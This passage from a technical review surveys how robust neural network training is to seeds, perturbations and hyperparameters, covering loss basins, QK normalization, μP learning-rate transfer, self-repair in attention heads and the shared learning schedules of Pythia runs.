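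Chang and colleagues also trained two full-length runs from one seed on the same kind of hardware. The distance between their final weights was 1.32 times the length of the weight vector, compared with 1.42 for runs with different seeds. Two unrelated vectors of equal length are typically about √2, or 1.41, lengths apart, so the shared seed had left only a slight resemblance. The loss on new text was still close to that of the other runs. Chang and colleagues didn't measure loss barriers, so we can't tell from these distances whether the two runs finished in different basins. After identical safety training, the two models agreed on which harmful prompts to refuse only slightly more than models from different seeds did.

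### Perturbations in language model training

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured barriers in language models. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, four with each of eight seeds. They left one run per seed undisturbed. In each of the other three, they replaced one of the 256 text sequences in the batch at step 200 of 9,536, as the learning rate reached its peak. Training was deterministic, so the runs for each seed were identical until that step.

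| Final comparison | Average barrier | Average distance between weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disturbed and undisturbed run, same seed | 0.148 | 235 |
| Undisturbed runs, different seeds | 4.93 | 533 |

The replacement moved the final weights 44 percent as far as changing the seed did, but the loss barrier was only 3 percent as high. Speck and Shepard conclude that the disturbed model moved within its basin. That conclusion depends on how strictly one defines a basin, because the loss still rises by 0.148 at the barrier, which corresponds to a perplexity about 16 percent higher. Some of the barrier between models trained from different seeds may come from differently ordered neurons.

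The content of the replaced sequence made no detectable difference to where the weights ended up. The final distances were within 2 percent of each other whether the sequence contained fluent prose or random characters. Fifty steps after the replacement, models that had seen a passage of prose predicted it better than models that hadn't. By the end of training this advantage was no longer detectable, although the weights were still displaced.

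The disturbance came after 2 percent of training, so the experiment gives little evidence about the first few steps. The low barrier fits the pattern in image classifiers, where networks become much more stable early in training.

Individual predictions can remain sensitive for longer. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and perturbed copies of it at several points in training. A weight perturbation of 0.00001 at step 2,000 changed the model's most likely next token at 35.7 percent of positions after 200 more steps, while the loss stayed nearly the same. When training continued for longer, perturbations at step 2,000 changed about 27 percent of these predictions after 1,000 steps, and those at step 4,000 changed only 1 to 1.5 percent.

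Such changes may not show up in the loss because many of them occur where the model assigns nearly equal probability to the top two tokens. A tiny shift in probability then changes which token ranks first but barely affects the average loss.

The most sensitive checkpoint tested came at step 1,500, 2,000 or 3,500, depending on the seed, so stability did not simply increase from the start. Much of the variation followed the learning rate, which correlated at 0.98 with how far apart the copies' updates were after 200 steps. The model may have seemed stable late in training mainly because its updates had become small. Restarting the learning rate schedule, as Frankle and colleagues did, would help test this.

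Liu and colleagues also found that perturbing Adam's running averages separated the runs about as much as perturbing the weights did. Two networks with identical weights can take different next steps if their running averages differ, so the repeated map for a model trained with Adam has to include these averages.

Language models that share more of their training are more alike overall. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) branched several runs from one partly trained model and gave each a different data order. The later the branches separated, the less their predictions disagreed, and the decline followed a power law.

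### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning less stable

Fine-tuning image classifiers from pretrained weights is often stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When they started from the final pretrained checkpoint, perturbations of up to 1 percent left barriers that rounded to zero. Fine-tuning was thus canalized toward the same basin, although the runs ended at different weights within it. A perturbation of 0.001 percent at the start of fine-tuning led to a final distance of 39.4 between the weights, and a perturbation of 1 percent led to a distance of 40.4.

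In some experiments with language models, by contrast, more pretraining led to higher barriers. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of text models, from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps into pretraining and fine-tuned them on five language tasks. On two of the tasks, both about whether one text supports another, the barriers were highest for the checkpoint with the most pretraining. When they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, on mathematics problems, later checkpoints again led to higher barriers.

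They suggest that a model can become so closely fitted to its pretraining data that small changes disrupt later fine-tuning on a new task, but they didn't test this explanation. The less stable starting point didn't produce worse models. On one of the two MultiBERT tasks, accuracy after fine-tuning was 91 percent from the last checkpoint and 84 percent from the first. Stability also didn't change consistently with pretraining across the tasks.

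This exception limits what one can infer from stability late in pretraining. A new task changes the loss, and the new loss may not correct deviations in the same directions as the old one. For example, Saphra and her coauthors fine-tuned text classifiers from the same pretrained model, and the classifiers still fell into distinct clusters.

### Basins and behavior

The barrier experiments indicate that, in most of the image classifiers tested, the choice of basin is not canalized at the start of training but becomes canalized as training proceeds. The GPT-2 results are consistent with this, although they don't cover the earliest steps.

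Networks that settle into the same basin may still differ in accuracy almost as much as networks in different basins. Summers and Dinneen trained image classifiers identically for the first 10 percent of training (50 of 500 epochs, or passes through the data), then let the random choices differ. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the choices differed from the beginning. Summers and Dinneen didn't measure the barriers between these networks, but a similar classifier studied by Frankle and colleagues had settled into a basin after 3 percent of training, so these networks may have shared a basin too.

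Conversely, the two-neuron example shows that networks on opposite sides of a barrier can behave identically. If two runs reach different basins, we still don't know whether they learned at different times, built different internal structures or would answer a new question differently.

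## Which design choices make training tolerate different hyperparameters

Unlike a seed, a learning rate can be slightly too high or far too high, so researchers can treat it as a graded disturbance, as Green and colleagues did with Fgf8, and plot the final loss against it. The curve is usually U-shaped. In its flat region, the loss is canalized against changes in the learning rate and barely responds to them, just as face shape barely changed while Fgf8 expression stayed above 40 percent of normal. The loss is much less canalized on the steep sides of the curve.

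### Learning-rate sensitivity

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reduced this curve to one number. Let ℓ(η) be the final loss on new text after training with a peak learning rate η, ℓ* the lowest such loss in the range tested, and ℓ₀ the loss before training. The learning-rate sensitivity is

S = average over η of [ min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ* ].

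Taking the minimum keeps a failed run from counting as worse than an untrained network. Wortsman and colleagues usually tested seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3. The two recipes below are invented, and both have ℓ₀ = 10.4.

| Peak learning rate | Final loss, recipe A | Final loss, recipe B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0003 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.003 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
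| 0.03 | 3.2 | failed |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | failed |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | failed |

Recipe A has a sensitivity of 0.2 and recipe B about 3.3, although the two perform the same at the best rate. Nearly all of B's sensitivity comes from the three failures, so the result depends heavily on the range of rates tested.

### How normalization limits attention scores

In a transformer, attention heads pass information between tokens. Each head computes a query and a key for every token, both lists of d numbers. The score that token i gives token j is

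z_ij = q_i · k_j / √d.

A function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and these determine how much information the token takes from each of the others.

Query and key vectors can grow during training. If both double in length, the attention scores quadruple. Softmax turns scores of 2 and 1 into weights of 73 and 27 percent, but scores of 20 and 10 into 99.995 and 0.005 percent, so a head with large scores takes nearly all its information from one token.

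Large queries and keys also magnify each training step. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, show that small changes Δq and Δk alter a score by about

Δz ≈ (q · Δk + Δq · k) / √d.

The longer the query vector, the more a given change in the key changes the score. This effect may contribute more to the failure than softmax does, since Wortsman and colleagues saw the same failure after replacing softmax with a function applied to each score separately.

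Query-key normalization (QK norm) divides each query and key by the root mean square of its entries before the head multiplies them. Each then has length √d, so no score can exceed √d, which is 8 when d = 64. Most versions also multiply the entries by learned gains, which can raise this limit.

QK norm has another effect: the loss no longer depends on the overall size of the query and key weights. Doubling these weights leaves the loss unchanged, halves its gradient and cuts its curvature to a quarter. The gradient g is also at right angles to the weights θ, so by Pythagoras a step of plain gradient descent always lengthens them:

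|θ_new|² = |θ|² + η²|g|².

If the learning rate is too high for the curvature, the weights grow quickly, which lowers the curvature until the steps stop overshooting. This is negative feedback, as in the fly embryo.

Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida (2026), in *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves*, proved that the curve of loss against learning rate has zero slope if all the weights have this property and training settles where the curvature is about 2 divided by the learning rate. In real transformers, only some weights have the property. When Ishikawa and colleagues changed the learning rate of one group of weights at a time in a small language model, the query and key weights were insensitive to the change, but the input weights of the feed-forward layers were highly sensitive.

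### What QK norm achieves and costs

With QK norm, Wortsman and colleagues could train a model with 1.2 billion weights at a learning rate of 0.3, the highest they tested. Without it, larger models failed at lower learning rates. By extrapolating the growth of the largest attention scores, they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion weights would fail at a rate of 0.01 without QK norm, and it did. Even with QK norm, sensitivity to the learning rate rose with model size, and faster with added depth than with added width.

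QK norm alone doesn't always prevent divergence at high learning rates. In *Screening Is Enough* (2026), a transformer with 45 million weights diverged at a learning rate of 1 with only QK norm, but completed training with QK norm plus either of two other normalization components. The learned multipliers can also undo part of QK norm's benefit. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that these multipliers kept growing in a model that makes predictions from tables after its developers added QK norm. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), by contrast, the largest score rose slowly and then leveled off.

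The placement of other normalization layers matters too. *Transforming Rank* (2026) reports that in image classifiers with normalization after each block, the highest usable learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.00003 as depth increased. The best accuracy remained at least 50 percent at every depth, so tuning the rate for each network would have hidden how narrow the usable range had become. The range did not narrow in networks with normalization before each block.

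Lowering the learning rate of the query and key weights can steady attention without QK norm. Anson and Aitchison stabilized a model with a billion weights with this change alone, at a base learning rate of 0.03, though QK norm gave a slightly lower loss overall.

QK norm also discards the information carried by the lengths of queries and keys. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, explain that a query's length controls how narrowly its token's attention is focused, and a key's length controls how strongly its token attracts attention. They tested whether models with 190 million weights use key length by swapping key lengths between texts. The loss rose by 0.188 in the ordinary model and by 0.00012 in the one with QK norm.

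In the main comparison, QK norm lowered the loss on new text from 4.19 to 4.10 in a model with 190 million weights, but with 7 billion weights the loss was 2.89 without it and 2.90 with it. QK norm may therefore not improve a large model's loss when training is already stable at the chosen learning rate.

### Keeping the best learning rate in place

People often tune the learning rate on a small model because trying many rates on a large one takes too much compute. This works only if both models have nearly the same best rate. Greg Yang and Edward Hu designed the maximal-update parametrization, or μP, so that widening a network doesn't change the size of its internal signals or how much each training step changes them.

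Consider a neuron that adds up n inputs,

h = Σ_j w_j · x_j.

If the initial weights are random with variance 1/n, the terms partly cancel, and h has about the same size at any width. The optimizer Adam then changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η. These changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of canceling:

Δh ≈ n · η · (typical size of x).

Quadrupling the width would therefore quadruple the effect of a step, so μP divides the learning rate of these weights by four. It leaves the embedding layer's learning rate unchanged, because that layer looks up a list of numbers for each token and doesn't sum over the width. It also adjusts the initial output weights and the scaling of the attention scores.

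If each training step has the same effect at every width, a learning rate that is too high for a narrow network should also be too high for a wide one. This argument is only a heuristic, but Hayou proved in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) that the best learning rate for linear networks approaches a fixed value as width grows.

A design choice can stabilize the best learning rate across model sizes without reducing learning-rate sensitivity, as μP did in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), the best rate drifted as models with QK norm got wider, but the range of nearly optimal rates expanded.

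### Where transfer fails

μP assumes that weight updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than the weights themselves do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that in language models this factor soon falls to about 1 at every width. From then on, μP's lower learning rate makes the updates of wide networks too small.

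Weight decay can correct this. In the usual version, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. The shrinkage eventually balances the growth from the updates, and each step then changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ). Dividing η by four in a network four times as wide halves that fraction, but multiplying λ by four restores it. In Kosson and colleagues' experiments, the best learning rate transferred well under μP only with this correction. They conclude that μP mainly acts as an extra warm-up.

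Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, give a different explanation. They tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate μP from a standard recipe. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate was enough to make the standard recipe transfer about as well as μP. Some of their recipes transferred reliably without weight decay, so its importance remains in dispute. Both groups agree, however, that μP's original assumptions don't hold for most of training.

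Transfer can also fail because the best learning rate converges too slowly as width increases. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) compare the gap between the best losses at width n and at infinite width with the extra loss an infinitely wide network would incur by using the best learning rate for width n. This extra loss is proportional to the square of the error in the learning rate. Suppose the gap shrinks as 1/n. If the error in the rate also shrinks as 1/n, the extra loss shrinks as 1/n², and tuning a small model saves computation. If the error shrinks only as 1/√n, the extra loss shrinks as 1/n, and tuning a small model has no such advantage. In one artificial task, the best learning rate under μP shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, so tests on narrower networks would have been misleading.

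### Do networks of different widths learn alike?

A shared best learning rate doesn't guarantee that a narrow and a wide network learn the same things. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, compared loss curves and individual predictions across widths under μP. On a large collection of simple images, networks with a width of 128 behaved much like far wider ones throughout training. On a language task, networks needed a width of about 4,000 to do the same. On harder tasks, narrower networks followed the wider networks' loss curve early in training and then fell behind.

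Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, compared models of different sizes after rescaling their loss curves. If a model trains for a total time T, and L₀ is the estimated loss that would remain however large the model and however long the training, the rescaled loss after a fraction x of training is

[L(xT) − L₀] / [L(T) − L₀].

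For transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights, trained on images or chess games, the rescaled loss curves were nearly identical. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled curves for models of different sizes differed by less than the unscaled curves for different seeds, for up to the last half of training. The rescaling explains part of this agreement, because dividing each run's loss by its final value makes every curve end at 1 and cancels some of the random variation that affected the whole run.

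When Qiu and colleagues replaced μP with the same learning rate at every width in a simpler type of network, the loss curves no longer coincided. This happened even for small networks whose final losses were almost identical, so two networks can reach nearly the same loss by different paths.

### Compensation after damage

Trained networks also have some redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled one attention layer of a language model and found that a later layer partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage redundancy.

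*Copy Suppression* (2023) traces this self-repair to particular heads in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers disabled three heads that copy that name to the output, then measured how much each later head's support for the right name changed. Two heads accounted for 39 percent of the total compensation. These heads normally lower the probability of a name that earlier heads have promoted, and they lower it less when the earlier heads are disabled. At least part of the repair therefore comes from weaker suppression rather than from backup heads taking over the copying.

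The repair is incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in a billion-weight model on a million tokens of text. Many heads in the later layers had partial backups, but disabling those heads still noticeably changed the output.

Self-repair, a trained model's ability to compensate for a disabled attention head, doesn't show that training tolerates different hyperparameters. Disabling a head leaves every other weight unchanged, whereas a different learning rate changes how all the weights develop. Disabling a head is therefore closer to injuring an adult fly than to raising an embryo without a gene.

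### Are these components buffers?

By the buffer test, QK norm buffers the final loss against changes in the learning rate, at least over the range that Wortsman and colleagues studied. Without it, runs at high learning rates fail while runs at low rates still succeed, so the final losses vary more. The best learning rate is also a trait, and μP can buffer it against changes in network width.

Neither result shows that these components make runs with different seeds more alike. The QK norm experiments compare learning rates rather than the variance between seeds, and Kalra and Barkeshli trained only one seed per configuration.

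Researchers have measured the variance between seeds for some other design choices:

- **Width.** Vyas and colleagues found that the variance in a network's outputs due to its initial weights is inversely proportional to width, as it would be if the network averaged independent inputs. Width is therefore a buffer in the strict sense. It also changes the average, since a single wide network outperformed an averaged group of narrow ones.
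- **Type of normalization.** In *Analyzing the Training Dynamics of Image Restoration Transformers* (2025), replacing standard layer normalization with a modified version made both the internal signals and the final image quality vary less between seeds.
- **Training length.** Summers and Dinneen trained image classifiers for between 50 and 2,000 passes through the data. Average accuracy differed by up to about 2 percentage points, but Summers and Dinneen found similar variance at every length, so training length was neither a buffer nor a potentiator for accuracy.

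There may be little variance to remove from a language model's final loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a model with 300 million weights five times for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, the combined standard deviation would have been about 0.0105, so they seem to overlap. Five runs per recipe are also too few for a sensitive test of buffering, because one standard deviation must be about 2.5 times the other to pass a conventional one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

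Line crossing, where removing a component changes which runs do well, is even harder to check for because the same seed can produce different initial weights after a change in architecture, whereas a yeast line keeps its genes when a drug inhibits Hsp90. Researchers would have to copy all the initial weights that the two versions have in common from one to the other, then train both with the same data order.

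The other settings also need to avoid favoring one design. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained language models with about 7 billion weights using Olmo 3's learning rate and schedule. Olmo 3 has QK norm and places its other normalization after each sublayer. Models that kept this placement but lacked QK norm consistently diverged. The placement may require QK norm, or the learning rate may have suited only models with QK norm. Repeating the comparison over a range of learning rates would help distinguish these explanations.

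### Selected or intrinsic?

Some of this tolerance is intrinsic. If averaging makes wide networks vary little between seeds, nobody has to select them for low variance. Self-repair in models trained without dropout is probably also a by-product, because the training loss doesn't measure how well a damaged network performs.

QK norm works for mathematical reasons, but it spread through selection among training recipes. Researchers introduced it in its current role after attention scores grew too large in an image model with 22 billion weights, and later developers kept it because it made training more reliable. It is now standard in model families such as Olmo 3 and Qwen 3. Gradient descent does not make a comparable selection within a run, because it lowers the loss of one network without comparing it with runs at other learning rates.

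Design choices selected for reliable training can hurt performance later. Bertsch and colleagues trained 26 models on the same data with different combinations of design choices, then extended all of them to handle longer texts. Replacing Olmo 3's QK norm and normalization placement with the more common arrangement raised the score on a long-text benchmark by 6 points. Adding both features to the Llama 3 design lowered it by 3.8 points. Before the extension, the models had scored almost the same on ordinary benchmarks, and those scores explained only 17 percent of the variation in long-text performance. The differences between the designs were cryptic variation, because their effects appeared only when the texts became longer.

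## Whether runs learn on the same schedule

Two runs can end with very different weights and still have learned the same things at about the same times. When researchers train a language model with several seeds, the runs usually learn on nearly the same schedule, but their answers to individual questions match much less closely.

### Fifty Pythia runs

The PolyPythias are the most detailed public record of how learning schedules compare across runs. Van der Wal and colleagues compared these runs and the original Pythia run of each size, fifty in all, with ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run took 143,000 steps through about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. Each has 154 checkpoints: the starting weights, ten more up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000. The software shuffled whole documents before cutting them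 into sequences, so no two seeds produced quite the same sequences.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests followed nearly the same curve in all runs of a given size, apart from two of the 410M runs. It improved most after step 1,000, then dropped somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every size except the largest. Four harder tests are weaker evidence of a shared schedule, because models of every size did no better than guessing on them.

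The networks' internal signals showed the same pattern. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as a word's part of speech, from these signals. If it succeeds, the signals contain that information. On seven such tasks, probe scores began to rise around step 1,000 and were close to their final level by step 10,000. The curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99.

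The models also developed an unwanted trait on the same schedule. Between steps 100 and 1,000, they began to learn grammatical gender agreement and shifted suddenly to a strong preference for male words on a test of gender bias.

### Agreement on individual answers

Two models can have the same accuracy and get different questions right. To compare individual answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

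κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected if the models answered independently, with each choosing each option as often as it actually does. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and agreement at the chance level gives κ = 0. For example, if two models each choose all four options equally often, p_e is 0.25. If they then give the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions, κ is 0.5.

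On two tests of science questions, agreement with the original Pythia run peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, when the runs had learned very little, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models start with the same wrong default answers. From step 10,000 onward, each run's answers grew steadily closer to its own final ones, which suggests that the runs were settling on different answers rather than still fluctuating.

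Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a related pattern in the models' full predictions. They took five seeds at each PolyPythia size and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of runs,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) · log[ p(token) / q(token) ],

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Averaged over 4,662 tokens of text, it went through four phases.

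| Steps | Difference between runs | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Almost constant | Every token about equally likely |
| 16–256 | Falls sharply | Each token's overall frequency, whatever the context |
| 256–2,000 | Rises sharply | Tokens that depend on the context |
| 2,000 onward | Falls slowly in larger models | Tokens that depend on longer contexts |

The loss fell steadily even while the runs were diverging. For example, after "She poured a cup of", two models might at first give "tea" a low probability that matches its overall frequency. Later both give "tea" 40 percent, but one gives another 40 percent to "coffee" and the other gives 40 percent to "water". If the next word is "tea", both predictions have improved, but they are less alike than before.

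The smallest models' predictions were about as far apart at the end of training as at the start. Across runs, predictions converged for frequent words and for function words such as "the", but ended further apart for rare words than they began. The timing of the phases was therefore more canalized than many of the predictions.

### Attention heads that arise on time

Some internal parts also appear at consistent times. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads typically emerged between steps 512 and 2,000. A single curve based only on training step accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the strongest such head across all sizes and seeds. The heads emerged somewhat earlier in larger models.

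In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied attention heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word. In "marinated lamb", such a head attends from "lamb" to "marinated", which marks the lamb as food. In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, attention to the informative word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest, so the timing of the change was more canalized than the head's position. Parts that arise on the same schedule may still work in different ways.

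Evidence from larger models is less direct. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, changing only the initial weights, and tested each model at 21 checkpoints. If runs follow the same accuracy curve but some are ahead of others, then approximately

spread in accuracy ≈ slope of the curve × spread in timing.

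If runs learn on different schedules, their scores should differ most while accuracy is rising fastest. Madaan and colleagues plotted scores on three tests during training and found that the spread between seeds stayed fairly constant as scores rose, which suggests that differences in timing were small. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation between seeds averaged 0.21 percentage points, and the final scores averaged 70.1 percent.

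But the first checkpoint came after 10 billion tokens, and the Pythia heads had appeared after 1 to 4 billion. Some of the 7B runs could have reached that stage earlier than others without anyone noticing. The runs also stopped too soon to test a later milestone, since all ten were still near chance at the end on the standard version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A single 13B model that Madaan and colleagues trained for longer improved abruptly at around 800 billion tokens, but nobody knows whether ten seeds would all improve at the same point.

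### A map of training

A training map compares whole runs without testing any particular skill. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, introduced the method, which uses a hidden Markov model. At each checkpoint t they compute 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. The hidden Markov model treats this list of numbers, z_t, as the visible sign of an unseen state s_t, and makes two assumptions:

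- The next state depends only on the current one, with probability p(s_t | s_{t−1}).
- In state k, the statistics follow a normal distribution with mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k.

An algorithm finds the probabilities, means and covariances that best fit all the runs together. The fitted model then assigns a state to every checkpoint, so a run becomes a sequence such as 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4. The map is a diagram of the states, with arrows for the transitions observed in the runs. If all runs go through the states in the same order, the map is a single line.

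Hu and colleagues found such a line for 40 runs of an image classifier. When they trained a small transformer with 40 seeds to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, the runs took several routes, and some generalized thousands of passes through the data before others. The difference came from how the networks were built and trained, not from the tasks themselves. Small changes that stabilized training made the timing of grokking (delayed generalization) less sensitive to the seed. Removing batch normalization (which rescales internal signals) and residual connections (which let signals skip layers) made image training more sensitive to the seed. Together, these two components therefore buffer the schedule against differences in seed.

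A hidden Markov model can divide any steady growth into successive states, so a single line of states doesn't prove that training has distinct stages. In the image classifier, the weights simply grew from each state to the next.

Van der Wal and colleagues fitted five-state maps to the Pythia runs. Apart from the two exceptional 410M runs, every run moved through the states in the same order. The table excludes those two runs and shows the average training step at which each move happened, along with the spread between seeds.

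| Weights | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

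Up to 160M parameters, both the order and the timing of the moves were consistent across runs. At 410M, the eight ordinary runs still shared the same order, but the timing of the first three moves varied by more than 20,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues don't explain this.

### The two runs that left the line

The exceptional runs were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model. Their loss spiked during training, and they were the only runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. A researcher who trained only one or two models could easily have missed both.

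On the map, the two runs entered state 2 too early and never made the usual move to state 3. They went to state 4 instead and then back to state 0. As they moved to state 4, the variance of the singular values rose. These values measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. When the variance later collapsed, accuracy dropped sharply.

The runs left the usual path long before their scores fell. To test whether the map could give an early warning, van der Wal and colleagues counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and used linear regression to predict its final accuracy. With the complete map, the counts explained 99 percent of the variance among the ten 410M runs, but predictions from only part of the map were unreliable until at least step 120,000, 84 percent of the way through training.

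The 99 percent is also weaker evidence than it looks. The five counts add up to the same total in every run, so any four determine the fifth. Four unrelated predictors would explain about 44 percent of the variance among ten runs by chance. Most of the variance came from the two bad runs. The results from smaller models are more persuasive. Maps fitted to the 31M, 70M or 160M models identified the same two 410M runs as poor, though a map fitted to the 14M models predicted accuracy badly.

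### Does the data set the schedule?

Runs may share a schedule because they all learn from the same text, in which some patterns are more common and simpler than others. If a pattern occurs at a fraction f of positions and learning it lowers the loss there by g, the average loss falls by f · g. Suppose learning how common "the" is lowers the loss by 0.5 at 5 percent of positions, while learning a rare fact lowers it by 5 at one position in a million. The first lowers the average loss by 0.025 and the second by 0.000005, so at first gradient descent can lower the loss far more by learning the common word, whatever the seed.

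Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the order that this explanation predicts. They analyzed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models trained on two text collections. The models' predictions first most closely matched the frequencies of single words, then those of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. The order was the same in transformers and in two non-transformer architectures. They also trained 18 models of their own, with six seeds per architecture. From step 80 onward, the probabilities these models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures. However, as Fehlauer and colleagues point out, two models that rank words identically but differ in confidence can still have a correlation near 1.

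The order in which models learn skills is also similar across recipes. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested models from four families on 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, making it plural or translating it. They recorded when each model first reached 80 percent accuracy on each task. Models reached this threshold at different times, but the rank correlation of the task order between models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early, while translation and multistep arithmetic came later.

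This result depends on the fixed threshold. The correlation dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead used a relative threshold, set at a certain fraction of each model's own best score. They argue, fairly, that a weak model can pass a relative threshold without being able to do the task. But they also ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last, so two models that failed at the same hard tasks would look more alike in their order of learning.

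### Or does the learning rate?

All the Pythia runs of one size also share a learning-rate schedule, which may partly determine when they reach milestones, since several fall close to its peak. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the networks' internal representations changed fastest around step 2,000, when warm-up ended, and more slowly as the learning rate declined. The attention heads appeared and the runs stopped diverging at about step 2,000 too. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that warm-up may have affected their phases. They also note that the three smallest models had the same learning rate but differed in how closely their runs agreed, so the learning rate can't be the only influence.

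Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, partly separated the two explanations. They trained Pythia models with the same learning-rate schedule on the same text samples, either in random order or sorted by word frequency, the age at which people learn the words, or the variety of verbs. A training map fitted to all the runs of the 14M-parameter model together had the same sequence of states for every order, but the time spent in each state differed. Sorting by word frequency lengthened one state, and the other two sorted orders lengthened the next. Since only the data order changed, the learning rate can't be the sole cause of the timing. It could still be the cause of the shared sequence, because the map uses statistics of the weights, and the learning rate affects how fast the weights change.

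Other settings affect the timing too. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. If B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in each sequence, these heads begin to form after about

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

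steps. With 1,024 tokens per sequence, the formula gives about 2,800 steps for a batch of 16 and 780 for a batch of 512. Model size made no significant difference, and three seeds gave similar times in each of the six configurations that Aoyama and colleagues repeated. When they changed how often word pairs recurred in the text, the heads developed faster or more slowly once they had begun to form, but the starting point did not change significantly.

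The formula is thus a reaction norm. The onset of these heads shifts with batch size and sequence length but is canalized against the seed.

The evidence suggests that models learn in a similar order mainly because of the data, since that order persists across architectures, model families and text collections. The timing depends more on the rest of the training recipe, though how much the learning rate matters is unclear. The modular addition runs show that models can learn at different times even with identical data and an identical learning-rate schedule. A direct test would vary only the warm-up length, with several seeds for each length, and check whether the milestones move with the learning-rate peak or stay at the same number of tokens.

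## Whether runs build the same internal structures

Runs that learn a skill on the same schedule may still use different parts of the network for it, as the Pythia runs did to distinguish word senses. Researchers who study the internal structure of networks usually analyze one trained model, so they need to know how far their findings apply to other models.

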